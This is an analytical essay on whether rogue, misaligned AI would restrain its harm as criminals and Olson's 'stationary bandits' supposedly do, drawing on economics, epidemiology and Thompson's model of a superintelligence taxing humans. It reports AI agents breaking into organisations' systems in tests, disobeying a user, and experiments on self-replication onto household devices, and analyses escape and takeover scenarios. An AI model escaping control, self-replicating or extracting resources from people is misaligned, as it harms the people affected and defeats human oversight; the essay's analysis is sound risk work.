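# Criminals' stake in the society they prey on, and whether rogue AI would share it

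## The argument and what it assumes

No large society has eliminated crime, though some governments suppress it very effectively. People who live among thieves, fraudsters and racketeers still go to work, pay taxes and keep money in the bank. One explanation for why society keeps functioning is that criminals need what they prey on. A thief wants shops with stock in them and money that holds its value, and a drug dealer wants customers with wages. Both would be worse off if the economy collapsed, so on this account the damage they do stays within limits.

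The same explanation now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, because AI developers have begun to find their own systems acting where nobody authorised them to act. Suppose some such systems settled permanently outside human control. Could a society live with them as it lives with crime? One line of reasoning leads to the answer no:

1. Criminals live off a working economy and a working state.
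2. That dependence limits the harm they do.
3. A society can therefore live with crime that it cannot eliminate.
4. A misaligned AI, roughly one whose goals are not those its makers intended, may not need that society.
5. So a society could not tolerate a permanent population of rogue AIs, misaligned systems outside human control, in the way that it tolerates permanent crime.

This argument is a reconstruction, not any one writer's position, though parts of it have been around for a while. *Outlaw Code*, an undated forum post, imagines programs that no human controls, hidden on rented servers and living by theft and money laundering. The economist Thompson (2026) starts from the same idea about predators and prey in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that even an AI far stronger than humanity would often have reasons of its own to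 let people keep producing.

Steps 1 and 3 are fairly easy to accept. Step 2 is a causal claim and needs more support than it usually gets. For example, Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, puts the damage from cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year worldwide and still judges it "largely manageable". His explanation is that defenders find and patch many weaknesses as soon as attackers do, or sooner, and it doesn't involve criminals' self-interest. So step 3 can be true even if step 2 is false.

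Step 5 also requires the assumption, missing from the earlier steps, that nothing else would restrain rogue AIs well enough. Even if dependence does restrain criminals, an AI without it lacks one restraint but may have others. If dependence does little to restrain criminals, then an AI's need for people shouldn't be much comfort either.

### Dependence, stake and restraint

The *host society* is the economy, state and population that a criminal or a rogue AI lives off. Everyday talk confuses dependence, stake and restraint. *Dependence* means needing something that the host society supplies. A *stake* is the share of the damage to the host society that falls on the one who causes it. *Restraint* is doing less harm than one could, for whatever reason.

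A burglar in a city of half a million people depends entirely on its prosperity, because without it there would be no laptops to steal and nobody to buy them. But his stake in that prosperity is tiny. Suppose the city produces £15 billion a year, he makes £25,000 a year from burglary, and his takings rise and fall in proportion to the city's output. He then receives one part in 600,000 of what the city produces, and he bears about that fraction of any harm he does to it. If a break-in costs the city £3,000, including the goods, the smashed door and the insurance claim, he loses half a penny in future takings. That loss is too small to deter him if he can sell the goods for £500.

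When a burglar passes a house by, the reason is probably a dog, a neighbour's camera or a light on upstairs, rather than his stake in society. A gang that takes a third of everything passing through a harbour bears roughly a third of the loss when traders leave, so it has more reason to hold back. The standard example is the economist Mancur Olson's bandits, who plunder less once they hold a territory. Even a large stake may fail to produce restraint. A gang leader who expects to be in prison soon may strip the harbour first, because the damage will arrive after he has gone. Restraint can also exist with hardly any dependence or stake. A tourist who will never return to a hotel may still leave its towels where they are.

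The argument that criminals spare the host society because they need it therefore assumes that they have a fairly large stake in it and look far enough ahead to care about that stake.

### What else could hold a criminal back

Fear of punishment is the obvious reason an AI might not steal, and it is the only one in Thompson's simplest model. An AI wants zinc that humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. It does best by stealing unpunished, next best by buying, and worst by stealing and being punished, so it buys whenever it expects humans to punish theft. Possible penalties include fines, caps on electricity and computing power, and loss of internet access. In this version of the model, the AI bears none of the damage it causes.

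Dependence can still restrain an AI by exposing it to penalties. A penalty works only if there is something to take away, and a society that supplies an AI's electricity can cut off the supply. An AI with a negligible stake in that society could therefore still behave well, provided that people could find it, agree to act and bear the losses that acting would cause. Step 2 looks more plausible if it covers this leverage as well as the stake, but it is then a claim about police, courts and power companies at least as much as about criminals' self-interest.

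Ordinary human feeling also helps keep an economy stable. Most people, including most criminals, want to fit in with those around them. They have relatives nearby and things they would not do for any amount of money, and very few plan to betray everyone they know. It is hard to say how much an economy's stability depends on these feelings, because no large economy has ever run without them.

A burglar also lacks the means to black out the city, even if he wanted to. California, which sued the AI developer OpenAI in November 2026, cited the danger of cyberattacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Nearly every individual criminal is incapable of harm on that scale. A society that has only dealt with criminals this limited may wrongly assume that they are choosing to hold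 back.

Which of these restrains criminals matters a good deal, because each applies differently to AI. If punishment keeps crime tolerable, we need to know whether anyone can identify and punish a system that can copy itself. If fellow feeling does, an AI's restraint depends on what it acquired in training. If criminals simply lack the means to do more harm, that offers less reassurance as AI systems become more capable, however much they need people. An AI's independence from the host society has the importance that the numbered argument gives it only if criminals are restrained by their stake in society. Campedelli (2025) raises a version of this problem for criminologists in *A Criminology of Machines* when he asks whether theories of crime developed for humans will be enough to explain what AI agents do to and with each other.

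### Misaligned AI and rogue AI

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and the goals that come out of training can differ from the ones they intended. Thompson describes two ways for this to happen. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right one but get a system that has learned a different goal that happened to score well during training. A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, similarly describes the alignment problem as a mismatch between what humans truly intend and what the AI understands and does.

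On this definition the difference may be slight. Thompson makes a much stronger assumption, that the AI gives human welfare no weight. The two kinds of AI could behave very differently, because a system with somewhat distorted goals might still avoid hurting people out of concern for them, while Thompson's AI would avoid hurting them only when that served its goals.

A *rogue AI* is a misaligned AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. This definition leaves out AI that works for criminals. In November 2026 a researcher named Anna Pham discovered an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) that had broken into a European telecoms provider and 13 affiliated firms. Its operator mostly let it run, and some of the operator's messages were two words long. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate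 în două săptămâni* reports that Pham said the agent was not rogue, since it did exactly what its operator had set it to do. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes another agent, which someone designed to run an entire cyberattack without human intervention. It probably wasn't rogue either. Unlike a rogue AI, such systems have a human being behind them, with whatever fears, scruples and stake in society that person has.

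Many writers use "rogue" more loosely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals against our interests, without mentioning who controls them. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, counts an agent that kept deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop. By the narrower definition, that agent was disobedient but not rogue, because its owner could still shut it down, and did. Others think the word already implies too much. A cyber security expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* objects that a failure of containment does not show an AI choosing to escape. That is a fair objection to reading motives into an incident, but whether anyone entitled to stop a system can do so is a separate question, and easier to check.

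A rogue AI is not necessarily a criminal, either, and the argument is only about those that do harm. An AI that paid its server bills by doing honest freelance programming would be rogue but might break very few laws, and other users of the network could perhaps tolerate it indefinitely.

As of mid-November 2026, nobody had established that any group of AI systems was supporting itself outside human control, and Sourbut, writing in October, still classed full escape as hypothetical. But during tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the developer's own models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to KPBS, California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times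 in testing, a higher number than the company had made public.

### Permanent presence

The numbered argument concerns rogue AIs that are *endemic*, meaning that they are suppressed but always present at some level. Epidemiologists use the word for diseases that persist in a population, and it applies equally well to burglary.

There is some evidence on how AI might become endemic. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether AI models could find poorly protected household devices, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading without human help. Small models could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2 and stronger models did complete it, though in simplified tests that left out some security steps. The researchers wrote that no full rogue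 replicator existed yet. They also advised people to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay", according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*

Their reason is that software spread across smart ovens and television boxes can't be switched off from one central point. Mirai, an older and conventional piece of malicious software, took over home routers and cameras. NDTV reports that when internet providers quarantined infected homes, they cleared 92% of infections in 14 days. If the remaining 8% could double every three days (the researchers expect a doubling time of "days"), infections would return to their old level about eleven days after the clean-up stopped, assuming there were enough vulnerable devices to spread to. Much like a police force, defenders in that position can keep the numbers low for as long as they keep working.

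People disagree about how bad such a population could get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, and *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (International Business Times UK, 2026) repeats his warning. When *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported on the idea in September, experts doubted that it was feasible.

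### Four questions

Whether a society could live with endemic rogue AI as it lives with crime depends on the answers to four questions.

- What restrains criminals? If it is mostly police, conscience and lack of means, step 2 fails as a claim about their stake, and the comparison with AI has to start from those other restraints.
- How long would AI need people? A rogue AI today would run on chips, electricity and cloud accounts that people maintain. It might also need human hands: *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes an AI agent that hires people to carry out the physical parts of a crime. Theft would not free it from this dependence. Criminals who steal access to AI models have run up bills of more than $100,000 a day for their victims, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, and an AI living on stolen access would need those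 victims to stay in business. Nobody knows how many years this state of affairs will last.
- What does the AI want, and how far ahead does it look? A system that cares only about finishing this afternoon's task has no use for next year's harvest, even if it depends on people for every watt.
- What do numbers and permanence change? A single AI that took a third of the world's output would bear about a third of the damage it did. Ten thousand rogue AIs sharing the same takings equally would each bear about one part in 30,000, which puts each of them much nearer to the burglar than to the gang in the harbour.

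## Why a predator may spare those it lives off

The best-known theory of why a thief might hold back began with a puzzle about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China, taxed their subjects heavily and pocketed much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was also famous for using his army to suppress banditry and for defeating White Wolf's large band. Most of Feng's subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, found this puzzling at first, because White Wolf's men robbed people and left, whereas Feng robbed the same people year after year.

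Olson's explanation is that people produce less when they expect to lose what they produce. A *roving bandit* takes everything he can and moves on. If farmers expect the next band to take the whole crop, they have no reason to sow one, and soon there is little to steal. A *stationary bandit* holds a territory, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share of what people produce. His victims can count on keeping the rest, so they sow, save and build, and he ends up with more than he could have taken by roving.

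A rational stationary bandit limits what he takes, and he also forbids murder and maiming, because dead or injured farmers produce less for him to take. He may even spend his own money on flood defences, as long as his share of the extra output covers the cost. He will do this even if he isn't kind, provided he has an *encompassing interest*, a stake in the society so large that he would lose more than he gained by harming it. Olson thought that government over large populations normally began this way, with a bandit who settled down and made himself ruler.

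### How large the stake has to be

Olson returned to the subject in his book *Power and Prosperity* (2000), and a blog post, Counago and Spaves' *What do you mean, "Metaphor"?* (2008), reprints the passage. The passage starts with a single thief in a society of a million people. Like the burglar in the city of half a million, he bears almost none of the damage he does, about a millionth, but he would bear the whole loss if he left a wallet alone, so he takes all the money in it. He would hold back only if the theft did something like a million times more damage than it was worth to him.

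By the same reasoning, a theft is profitable only if the thief's share of the district's losses is smaller than his gain divided by those losses. Suppose that stealing tools from a building site gains a thief $1,000 and costs the district $3,000 in lost work, new fencing and higher insurance. He profits if he bears less than a third of the losses. Stripping $1,000 worth of copper out of an electricity substation might cost the district $100,000, so a thief who bears just over 1% of the losses would be better off leaving it alone. A small stake can therefore deter very wasteful damage and still leave ordinary theft profitable.

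Olson applied this rule to legal predators as well. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop seeking favours until those favours cost society at least a hundred times what its members gain.

A gang that controls all the crime in a neighbourhood is more like the gang in the harbour, because its own income falls when robberies drive shops and residents away. The passage in Counago and Spaves concludes that a mafia with a secure monopoly would commit no robberies at all. It would instead sell protection, against itself and against the criminals it kept out, and would collect more in fees when business was good. Olson took outbreaks of theft in a mafia's territory as a sign that it was losing its monopoly. He believed that studies of monopolised crime supported his view, though real gangs may behave differently.

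Olson did not think that a stake in society restrains ordinary criminals. He wrote that only punishment keeps crime from paying for the lone thief, and that punishment doesn't always suffice. So the best theory of restraint by stake leaves out burglars, muggers and most fraudsters. It covers a gang with a local monopoly, and fits a warlord better still, because he doesn't have to share the territory's income with a government's tax collectors. Organised crime tends to grow where the state is distant or absent, or where it has banned a trade that it cannot stamp out, so criminals with a large stake will mostly live where the state has already lost some control.

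### How much a monopolist takes

McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, a paper that first came out in 1996, worked out how far a bandit with a territory of his own would limit his theft. A simple case shows the reasoning. Suppose a territory produces 100 when nobody takes anything, and people produce less as the bandit takes more, so that output is 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is the share he takes. He then collects

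100 × *t*(1 − *t*).

If he takes 95%, output is 5 and he collects 4.75. If he cuts his share to 90%, people keep twice as much of each unit they produce, so output doubles to 10 and he collects 9. His takings keep rising until his share falls to 50%, where output is 50 and he collects 25. Below that, the extra output no longer makes up for his smaller share, and at 40% he collects only 24.

This restraint is still fairly harsh. People produce half of what they could and keep half of that, which is much more than roving bandits would leave them. But the bandit stops cutting his share long before they would want him to. He has no reason to go from 50% to 49%, because he would lose 0.01, even though they would gain about 1. Olson thought that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected as much tax as they could.

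The bandit's share also determines how much he spends on his victims. A bandit who takes 50% of output gets back half of any increase, so he pays for levees or roads until another dollar would add less than $2 to output. A bandit who takes a third would stop sooner, when another dollar would add less than $3.

Now suppose that he also owns a fifth of the legal economy, perhaps some farms and a haulage firm, and that his own businesses pay the levy like everyone else's. His income becomes

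100(1 − *t*) × [*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*)],

which is highest when he takes 37.5%. Output rises from 50 to 62.5. He collects about 1.6 less in theft than he would at 50%, but his businesses earn 2.8 more. If he owned half the legal economy he would take nothing at all, because any theft would cost his businesses more than it brought him. Economists call an interest on this scale *super-encompassing*.

Owning legal property can restrain a predator more than depending on what he takes from his victims. A bandit with no honest income depends on his victims for everything he has and still takes half of what they produce. Olson used the same reasoning to explain why a self-interested majority in a democracy would tax less heavily than a dictator. High taxes reduce the majority's own earnings as well as its tax revenue.

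All this assumes the bandit wants as much income as he can get. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts the assumption suits actual stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao. Olson had a partial answer: he thought the main harm from autocrats came from their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger domains, all of which take resources. A dictator who wants tanks has as much reason to keep the factories running as one who wants palaces. But some rulers want things that output doesn't buy. A dictator set on remaking his people, or on getting rid of some of them, may accept a smaller harvest to do it. Olson himself conceded that rational self-interest was "obviously much too simple" as an account of human motives.

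### How far ahead the predator looks

The output formula leaves out time. When bandits arrive in September, the harvest is already in the barn, so taking all of it doesn't shrink it. The loss comes the following year, when nobody sows. A bandit's restraint therefore depends on how much he cares about next year. Economists measure this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that is multiplied by next period's gain to get its value today. At 0.9, the promise of $100 next year is worth $90 now.

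In the first example, the bandit's subjects have just brought in a harvest of 50. If he takes his usual 25, he can expect 25 every year, which is worth 25/(1 − δ) to him today, where δ is his discount factor. If he seizes all 50, people stop sowing and he gets nothing afterwards. He gains more by restraint when 25/(1 − δ) is greater than 50, which means when δ is above 0.5. At 0.9 the steady income is worth 250, but at 0.4 it is worth less than 42, so he seizes the whole harvest.

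A bandit may have a low discount factor because he is impatient, or because he may lose his territory and somebody else will collect next year's share. Suppose he is quite patient and would accept $95 now instead of a certain $100 next year, but has only an even chance, by his own estimate, of surviving each year. His effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and he takes everything. He has become what Olson calls a roving bandit, even though he stays in one place. War can have the same effect, because a warlord who can't tell where his borders will be next spring has little reason to spare the villages along them, even if he is confident of ruling somewhere.

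A ruler needs far more patience to spare property that lasts for decades. If a mill is worth $1,000 and brings in $50 a year in tax, he gains by seizing and selling it unless he expects to stay in power for more than twenty years, even without discounting future income. Olson used this reasoning to explain the long history of rulers confiscating estates, repudiating loans and debasing coinages. He also thought it gave a king's subjects a sincere reason to wish him a long life, and preferably an heir he cared about. He expected autocracies to do well for a generation at most, because no one could be sure who would rule next.

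A bandit's restraint also depends on what his victims expect. Farmers sow because they believe the bandit will leave them half the harvest, though no court can make him keep that promise. If they stop believing him, they sow less, and he then has less to lose by breaking the promise. Even a patient bandit can end up with very little to tax if his subjects think he is impatient.

A predator with a short horizon also needs a larger stake before it will show restraint. Suppose the $3,000 of damage from the stolen tools arrives a year after the theft, and the thief's discount factor is 0.5. The damage then counts as $1,500 today, and he has to bear two thirds of it, rather than one third, before the theft stops paying. If his discount factor is below one third, he would gain from the theft even if he bore the whole loss.

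### When the cost comes from the police

The economist Schelling, in *Crime and Economics*, gave another reason in the 1960s why size can make criminals more careful. A hijacker who has robbed a truck driver may be tempted to kill him, because the driver is a witness. The killing causes public outrage, and the police respond by cracking down on everybody in the trade. The hijacker himself suffers little from the crackdown, but an organisation that ran most of the city's hijacking would suffer a lot, so it would have good reason to forbid the killing. Economists say such an organisation *internalises* the cost, which means that a loss that used to fall on others now falls on whoever makes the decision. Schelling compared this to whaling, where the industry as a whole has an interest in leaving enough whales to breed, but a single whaler takes what he can.

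Suppose, using invented figures, that silencing the driver is worth $20,000 to the hijacker and that the resulting crackdown costs the city's criminals $500,000 in total. A hijacker with a thousandth of the city's criminal business would lose only $500, so he would gain from the killing. An organisation with a tenth of that business would lose $50,000, so it would stop him.

The calculation is the same as for the mafia that loses income when shops close, but the mafia loses because its neighbourhood gets poorer, while the hijacking organisation loses because voters are angry and the police can respond. The driver's value to the economy hardly matters. An organisation like this avoids harm that people notice and punish, but it might tolerate greater harm that nobody traces to it. If the police could no longer respond, it would lose its reason for sparing witnesses. Schelling's argument therefore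 supports the claim that punishment restrains criminals at least as well as it supports the claim that their stake in society does. He was cautious about the argument, calling it "not a decisive argument" and adding that it need not apply to every criminal trade.

He also observed that police and criminals sometimes reach tacit understandings, rather like the limits that countries at war place on their weapons. This is another advantage of criminals being organised, because a deal with a lone hijacker binds nobody else.

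Schelling also noticed that some criminals need the state because its laws keep honest competitors away, which lets them charge high prices for forbidden goods. Ordinary shops would take over the trade if the state stopped enforcing the ban, and there would be no trade left if it enforced the ban perfectly. A criminal monopolist does best when enforcement is between these extremes. Schelling's example of a ban enforced too weakly was the one on selling cigarettes to teenagers. No gang could corner that market, because every 21-year-old was a possible supplier and the law did nothing effective to stop them. A drug cartel therefore depends on a working state but wants one that works only moderately well, and it has no interest in strengthening the police, even though they keep its prices up.

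### Buchanan's defence of criminal monopoly

*Defense of Organized Crime* (Buchanan, 1972) argued that if large criminal organisations behave better than small ones, society might be wise to tolerate some of them. A monopoly sells less than competing firms would, at a higher price. Economists usually object to this, but selling less is an advantage when society wants less of the product. Suppose customers in a city buy 100 − *P* units of an illegal drug at a price of *P* dollars, and each unit costs $20 to supply. Competing gangs push the price down to about $20 and sell 80 units. A monopolist makes the most money by charging $60 and selling 40.

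Buchanan also argued that extra police spending eventually reduces crime by less and less. Once spending reaches that point, a few large groups are cheaper to watch and control than many small ones.

The monopolist in this example sells less of the drug to raise its price, and would do so even if he had no stake in the city's prosperity. This argument applies only to crimes that have customers. A burglar has no price to raise, so a monopoly of burglary would reduce burglaries only if the monopolist cared about the neighbourhood's future income, as the mafia does when it collects protection money.

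Jürgen Backhaus published a reply in 1979, and David Sisk, who was concerned with police corruption, published another in 1982. Corruption is the weak spot, because a criminal has to win a monopoly and then defend it. Schelling pointed out that a criminal in a black market has two reasons to bribe police officers, since they can ignore his crimes and can also put a competitor out of business. The monopolist in the example sells fewer drugs than competing gangs did, but he makes a profit of $1,600, where they made next to nothing. He can afford to spend nearly all of it on gunmen and bribes to keep rivals out, and the bribes make the city's police force worse.

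A large organisation may also have lower costs, which would lead it to sell more, but not enough to match competing gangs in this example. Even if the monopolist could supply the drug for nothing, he would sell 50 units, while the gangs would sell 80.

There may also be fewer such monopolies than newspapers and prosecutors suggest. According to the economics site Econlib, they often make organised crime sound like General Motors, with a few kingpins in charge of thousands of subordinates, but the economics of organisations makes this structure unlikely. In a loose network of crews, nobody can set the price or forbid the killing of witnesses.

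### Parasites and their hosts

Biologists have a similar theory about disease, the *trade-off theory* of virulence. A strain of a pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host infects more people each day, but it also kills the host sooner, which stops that host from spreading it. Natural selection favours the strain that causes the most new infections over the whole course of an illness. Strains that kill too quickly leave fewer descendants, so this restraint can evolve without foresight.

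Roy Anderson and Robert May put the theory into mathematical form around 1980. In a population where nobody is immune, one case leads on average to

R₀ = β(α)*N* / (μ + α + γ)

new infections. Here α is the rate at which the disease kills its hosts, β is the rate at which it spreads, *N* is the number of people it could infect, μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes and γ is the rate at which they recover. If β rises with α, but by less and less, R₀ is highest at some middling level of deadliness.

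A virus of middling virulence can still be very deadly. When Australia released the myxoma virus against its rabbits in 1950, the virus killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains took over within a few years, but even these killed most of the rabbits that caught them.

Bruno Walther and Paul Ewald compared human respiratory pathogens in 2004 and found that those that survive longer outside the body tended to be deadlier. The smallpox virus and the tuberculosis bacterium, for example, last much longer there than the viruses that cause most colds. They argued that a pathogen that can survive outside the body until it reaches another host loses less by making its current host bedridden or killing it.

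The formula only partly supports the conclusion that anything able to live without its host will treat it worse. If surviving outside the body doubled β at every level of deadliness, R₀ would double everywhere and its peak would stay in the same place. In a 1996 model by Sebastian Bonhoeffer and colleagues, survival outside the host made no difference to the deadliness that selection favoured once the disease had settled to a steady level. Hardiness makes a pathogen deadlier only if it reduces what the pathogen loses by killing its host, and a correlation across a modest number of diseases can't establish that. The trade-off theory has also faced wider criticism. Samuel Alizon and colleagues concluded in a 2009 review that trade-offs exist but often not in the simple form the theory assumes, partly because of competition between strains within a single host and the effects of the immune system.

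### What has to be true for a stake to restrain

A predator's stake in its victims will hold it back only if it bears a large share of the damage it does and expects to be around to feel it. The predator must also continue to need the victims and have them more or less to itself, since a rival may take whatever it leaves.

A predator can meet the condition of continued need as long as it still gains from its victims, even if it could survive without them. Suppose the bandit who collects 25 a year from his peasants also acquires a silver mine that brings in another 100. He could now live very comfortably without the peasants, but if he wants as much income as possible, he still does best by taking half of their output, because the mine brings in the same amount however he treats them. As with the hardy pathogen, another source of income does not by itself make him harsher.

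The bandit would stop sparing the peasants if he found a better use for the land they occupy. Olson thought the stationary bandit was less like a wolf among elk than a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water. One reader of Counago and Spaves responded with an old socialist joke about whether a slaughterhouse can be reformed in the interests of the cattle. A rancher also keeps cattle only while nothing else pays better on the same land. Suppose the peasants bring the bandit 25 a year, and machines could farm his territory without them. He would keep the peasants if the machines could earn him 20 a year after costs. If they could earn him 30, he would clear the peasants off, even if he had a complete monopoly and expected to rule for decades. Patience would not protect them, because the more he cares about the future, the more an extra 5 a year is worth to him.

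## The view that self-interest would restrain misaligned AI too

Some economists and legal scholars think Olson's reasoning about bandits would also apply to AI. A bandit spares farmers because he wants next year's harvest, whether or not he likes them. On this view, even an AI without good values would treat people tolerably if it wanted things they would otherwise stop producing.

Thompson applies this argument to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans. He accepts most of the pessimists' assumptions. The AI gives human welfare no weight and keeps acquiring resources, and in three of his four cases no government can punish it. In his standard example, its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it seeks zinc, which people own. He also assumes that the AI will get its zinc in whichever way uses the fewest resources. He expects this of almost any AI, because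 wasting resources would leave it fewer for its goal. Over the four cases, he removes people's defences one at a time.

### An AI that people can punish

In the simplest case, the AI correctly predicts whether people would punish it for stealing zinc, and buys the zinc if they would. Suppose people lose 10 units if they let a theft go. If they would lose only 6 in total by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do that, so the AI buys. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, perhaps because it runs half the country's hospitals, they will let the theft go, so the AI steals.

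Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime because catching every criminal would cost too much, and concludes that the best amount of AI wrongdoing to allow may be above zero. He applies the same reasoning to pollution, since an AI that pollutes a river to make paperclips has in effect taken clean water without paying for it.

If their threat is believable, people do as well here as in any of his cases, because the AI pays the market price and both sides gain. Their position may be even stronger than in the model, which covers only a single theft. A government that expected a hundred more might punish the first one at a loss to deter the rest.

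### AIs that people can leave

Now suppose the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. Each AI can rob the people in its own area but can't rob another AI. People can move part of their zinc production to another area. If the local AI takes everything, they leave for good, so it may do better to *skim*, taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". Each family moves when it expects to lose less elsewhere, so nobody has to organise the departure.

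A patient AI takes some of its subjects' zinc every year and gives them nothing in return. An impatient one takes everything in the first year, and people then move to a rival, which takes a share of their zinc every year instead.

Moving to a rival AI's territory helps people only if the rival takes less from them. Thompson assumes it will, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is more benevolent. If every AI took everything, people would have no reason to move. Moving also helps only if the AIs have something like territories. An AI that steals through the internet might rob people wherever they went, whereas a warlord's army can't be in two valleys at once.

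### An AI with no rivals

In the third case, people have nowhere else to go because the AIs have colluded or one is much stronger than the rest. An AI in this position is like Olson's stationary bandit, with an encompassing interest in what people produce. It can take a share of their output every year, which Thompson calls taxing although people get nothing in return, or it can take everything at once and get much less in later years.

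Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each year after that, *T* what it would get every year by taxing, and δ its discount factor. Taxing from now on is worth

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − δ)

today. Stealing is worth *S* now plus *s* in every later year, or

*S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

The AI does at least as well by taxing when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

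Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose the AI can take 30 tonnes of zinc every year, or take all 100 tonnes now and find only 5 tonnes a year afterwards. Stealing gains it 70 tonnes this year and loses it 25 in every later year. The condition becomes 95δ ≥ 70, so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least about 0.74. At a discount factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 150 tonnes and stealing 120, so the AI taxes. At 0.6, taxing is worth 75 tonnes and stealing 107.5, so it steals. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims, except that *s* is then the amount it can still take after people have started to leave.

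The condition implies that people are safer from robbery the less they would produce after one, which is a problem for those who have to keep working. If they would still produce enough for the AI to take 20 tonnes a year after the theft, rather than 5, it would prefer taxing only if its discount factor were at least 0.875. If it could take 30 tonnes a year from them regardless, it would always steal first.

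Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software doesn't die of old age and most of its existence lies ahead of it, though a long life doesn't guarantee long-sighted goals. He argues that even something so capable would want zinc from people because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that a producer who is better at everything still gains by leaving some work to others. Suppose an hour of the AI's computing could produce either ten tonnes of zinc or engineering work that it values as much as fifty tonnes. It would give up five tonnes' worth of engineering for every tonne of zinc it made, so it would rather have people make the zinc, even if they are much slower.

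This shows that human work can be useful to a far more capable AI, but not that the work is worth more to the AI than the land and electricity people use. The peasants whose bandit could replace them with machines had the same problem.

### How people would live under it

Thompson says that people under such an AI avoid catastrophe, but his model sets no minimum standard of living. The AI leaves them enough zinc to give them a reason to make more. It might also invest in them, as Olson's bandit invests in flood defences, if healthier or better-educated people would produce more for it to take.

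A misaligned AI might even limit its own power. Thompson points out that rulers have sometimes accepted limits to persuade their subjects to invest, and suggests that an AI could offer a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair hearing before it took anything. Like the promises of Olson's bandit, these would raise output only if people believed them, but nobody could punish the AI for breaking them.

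Thompson also considers whether the AI might enslave people, and decides that this would change his argument very little. A slave owner takes everything a person produces without paying a market wage. A patient AI that owned slaves would still provide food, healthcare and education if these raised long-run output, and would avoid torture that lowered it. He concludes that self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty".

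That protection is narrow, because some cruelty is profitable. Many slave owners in the American South whipped people to raise output. An owner's interest in output also does little to protect someone who costs more to feed than she produces, such as an old woman with no children who would work harder for her sake. Thompson's argument gives some reason to think a patient AI would be less likely to destroy a productive population, but much less reason to think that population would have lives worth living.

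### An AI that comes only once

In the last case, the AI has no long-term stake. It has one chance to take zinc, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same supply and it can't count on finding any next year. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of why bandits and their potential victims traded in precolonial west central Africa.

People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only what they need to live on. The AI can then steal what little there is, ignore people and look for zinc elsewhere, or pay them in advance to produce more. Thompson assumes that ignoring them beats stealing so little, since even an easy theft takes time and computing power that the AI could put to better use.

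Suppose that zinc bought from people would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and that the AI gets 40 by ignoring them. If it pays in advance, it has to wait for the zinc, so the purchase is worth 50β today, where β is its discount factor for the wait. Buying is worthwhile if 50β is at least 40, or β is at least 0.8. If the AI is less patient than that, it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence.

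This result gives people some bargaining power over an AI that they can neither punish nor escape. They don't have to organise a strike, since each producer has his own reason not to build up a surplus for somebody else to steal. But the villagers in Leeson's setting could feed themselves if trade stopped, whereas most people in a modern city can't, so they would find it hard to wait for an offer. Withholding future output also doesn't protect what people already own, such as mines, land and power stations.

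The model also overstates people's incentive to keep their side of the bargain, because it leaves out the work they would save by cheating. In the model, if they take the payment and produce nothing, the AI seizes what little they have, so they deliver. But if digging the zinc were worse for them than losing their few possessions, they would take the money and not dig, and an AI that expected this wouldn't pay.

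Thompson writes that people get worse off from each case to the next, but his own payoffs don't fully support this. People whom the AI pays in advance receive their highest payoff, the same as in ordinary trade, whereas people whom it taxes suffer a loss every year. Those paid in advance may be less secure when the AI has no lasting interest in them, but if it is patient enough to pay, they are better off in the model than those it taxes.

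### What has to go wrong

Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, can happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is also impatient. He thinks this makes catastrophe much less certain than writers on AI risk usually suppose.

Three defences are less reassuring if the same thing can defeat several of them. If each has an even chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in eight. But an AI strong enough to ignore every government may well be strong enough to stop people leaving. If those two defences always fail together, the chance of all three failing doubles to one in four, because only patience is left once they fail.

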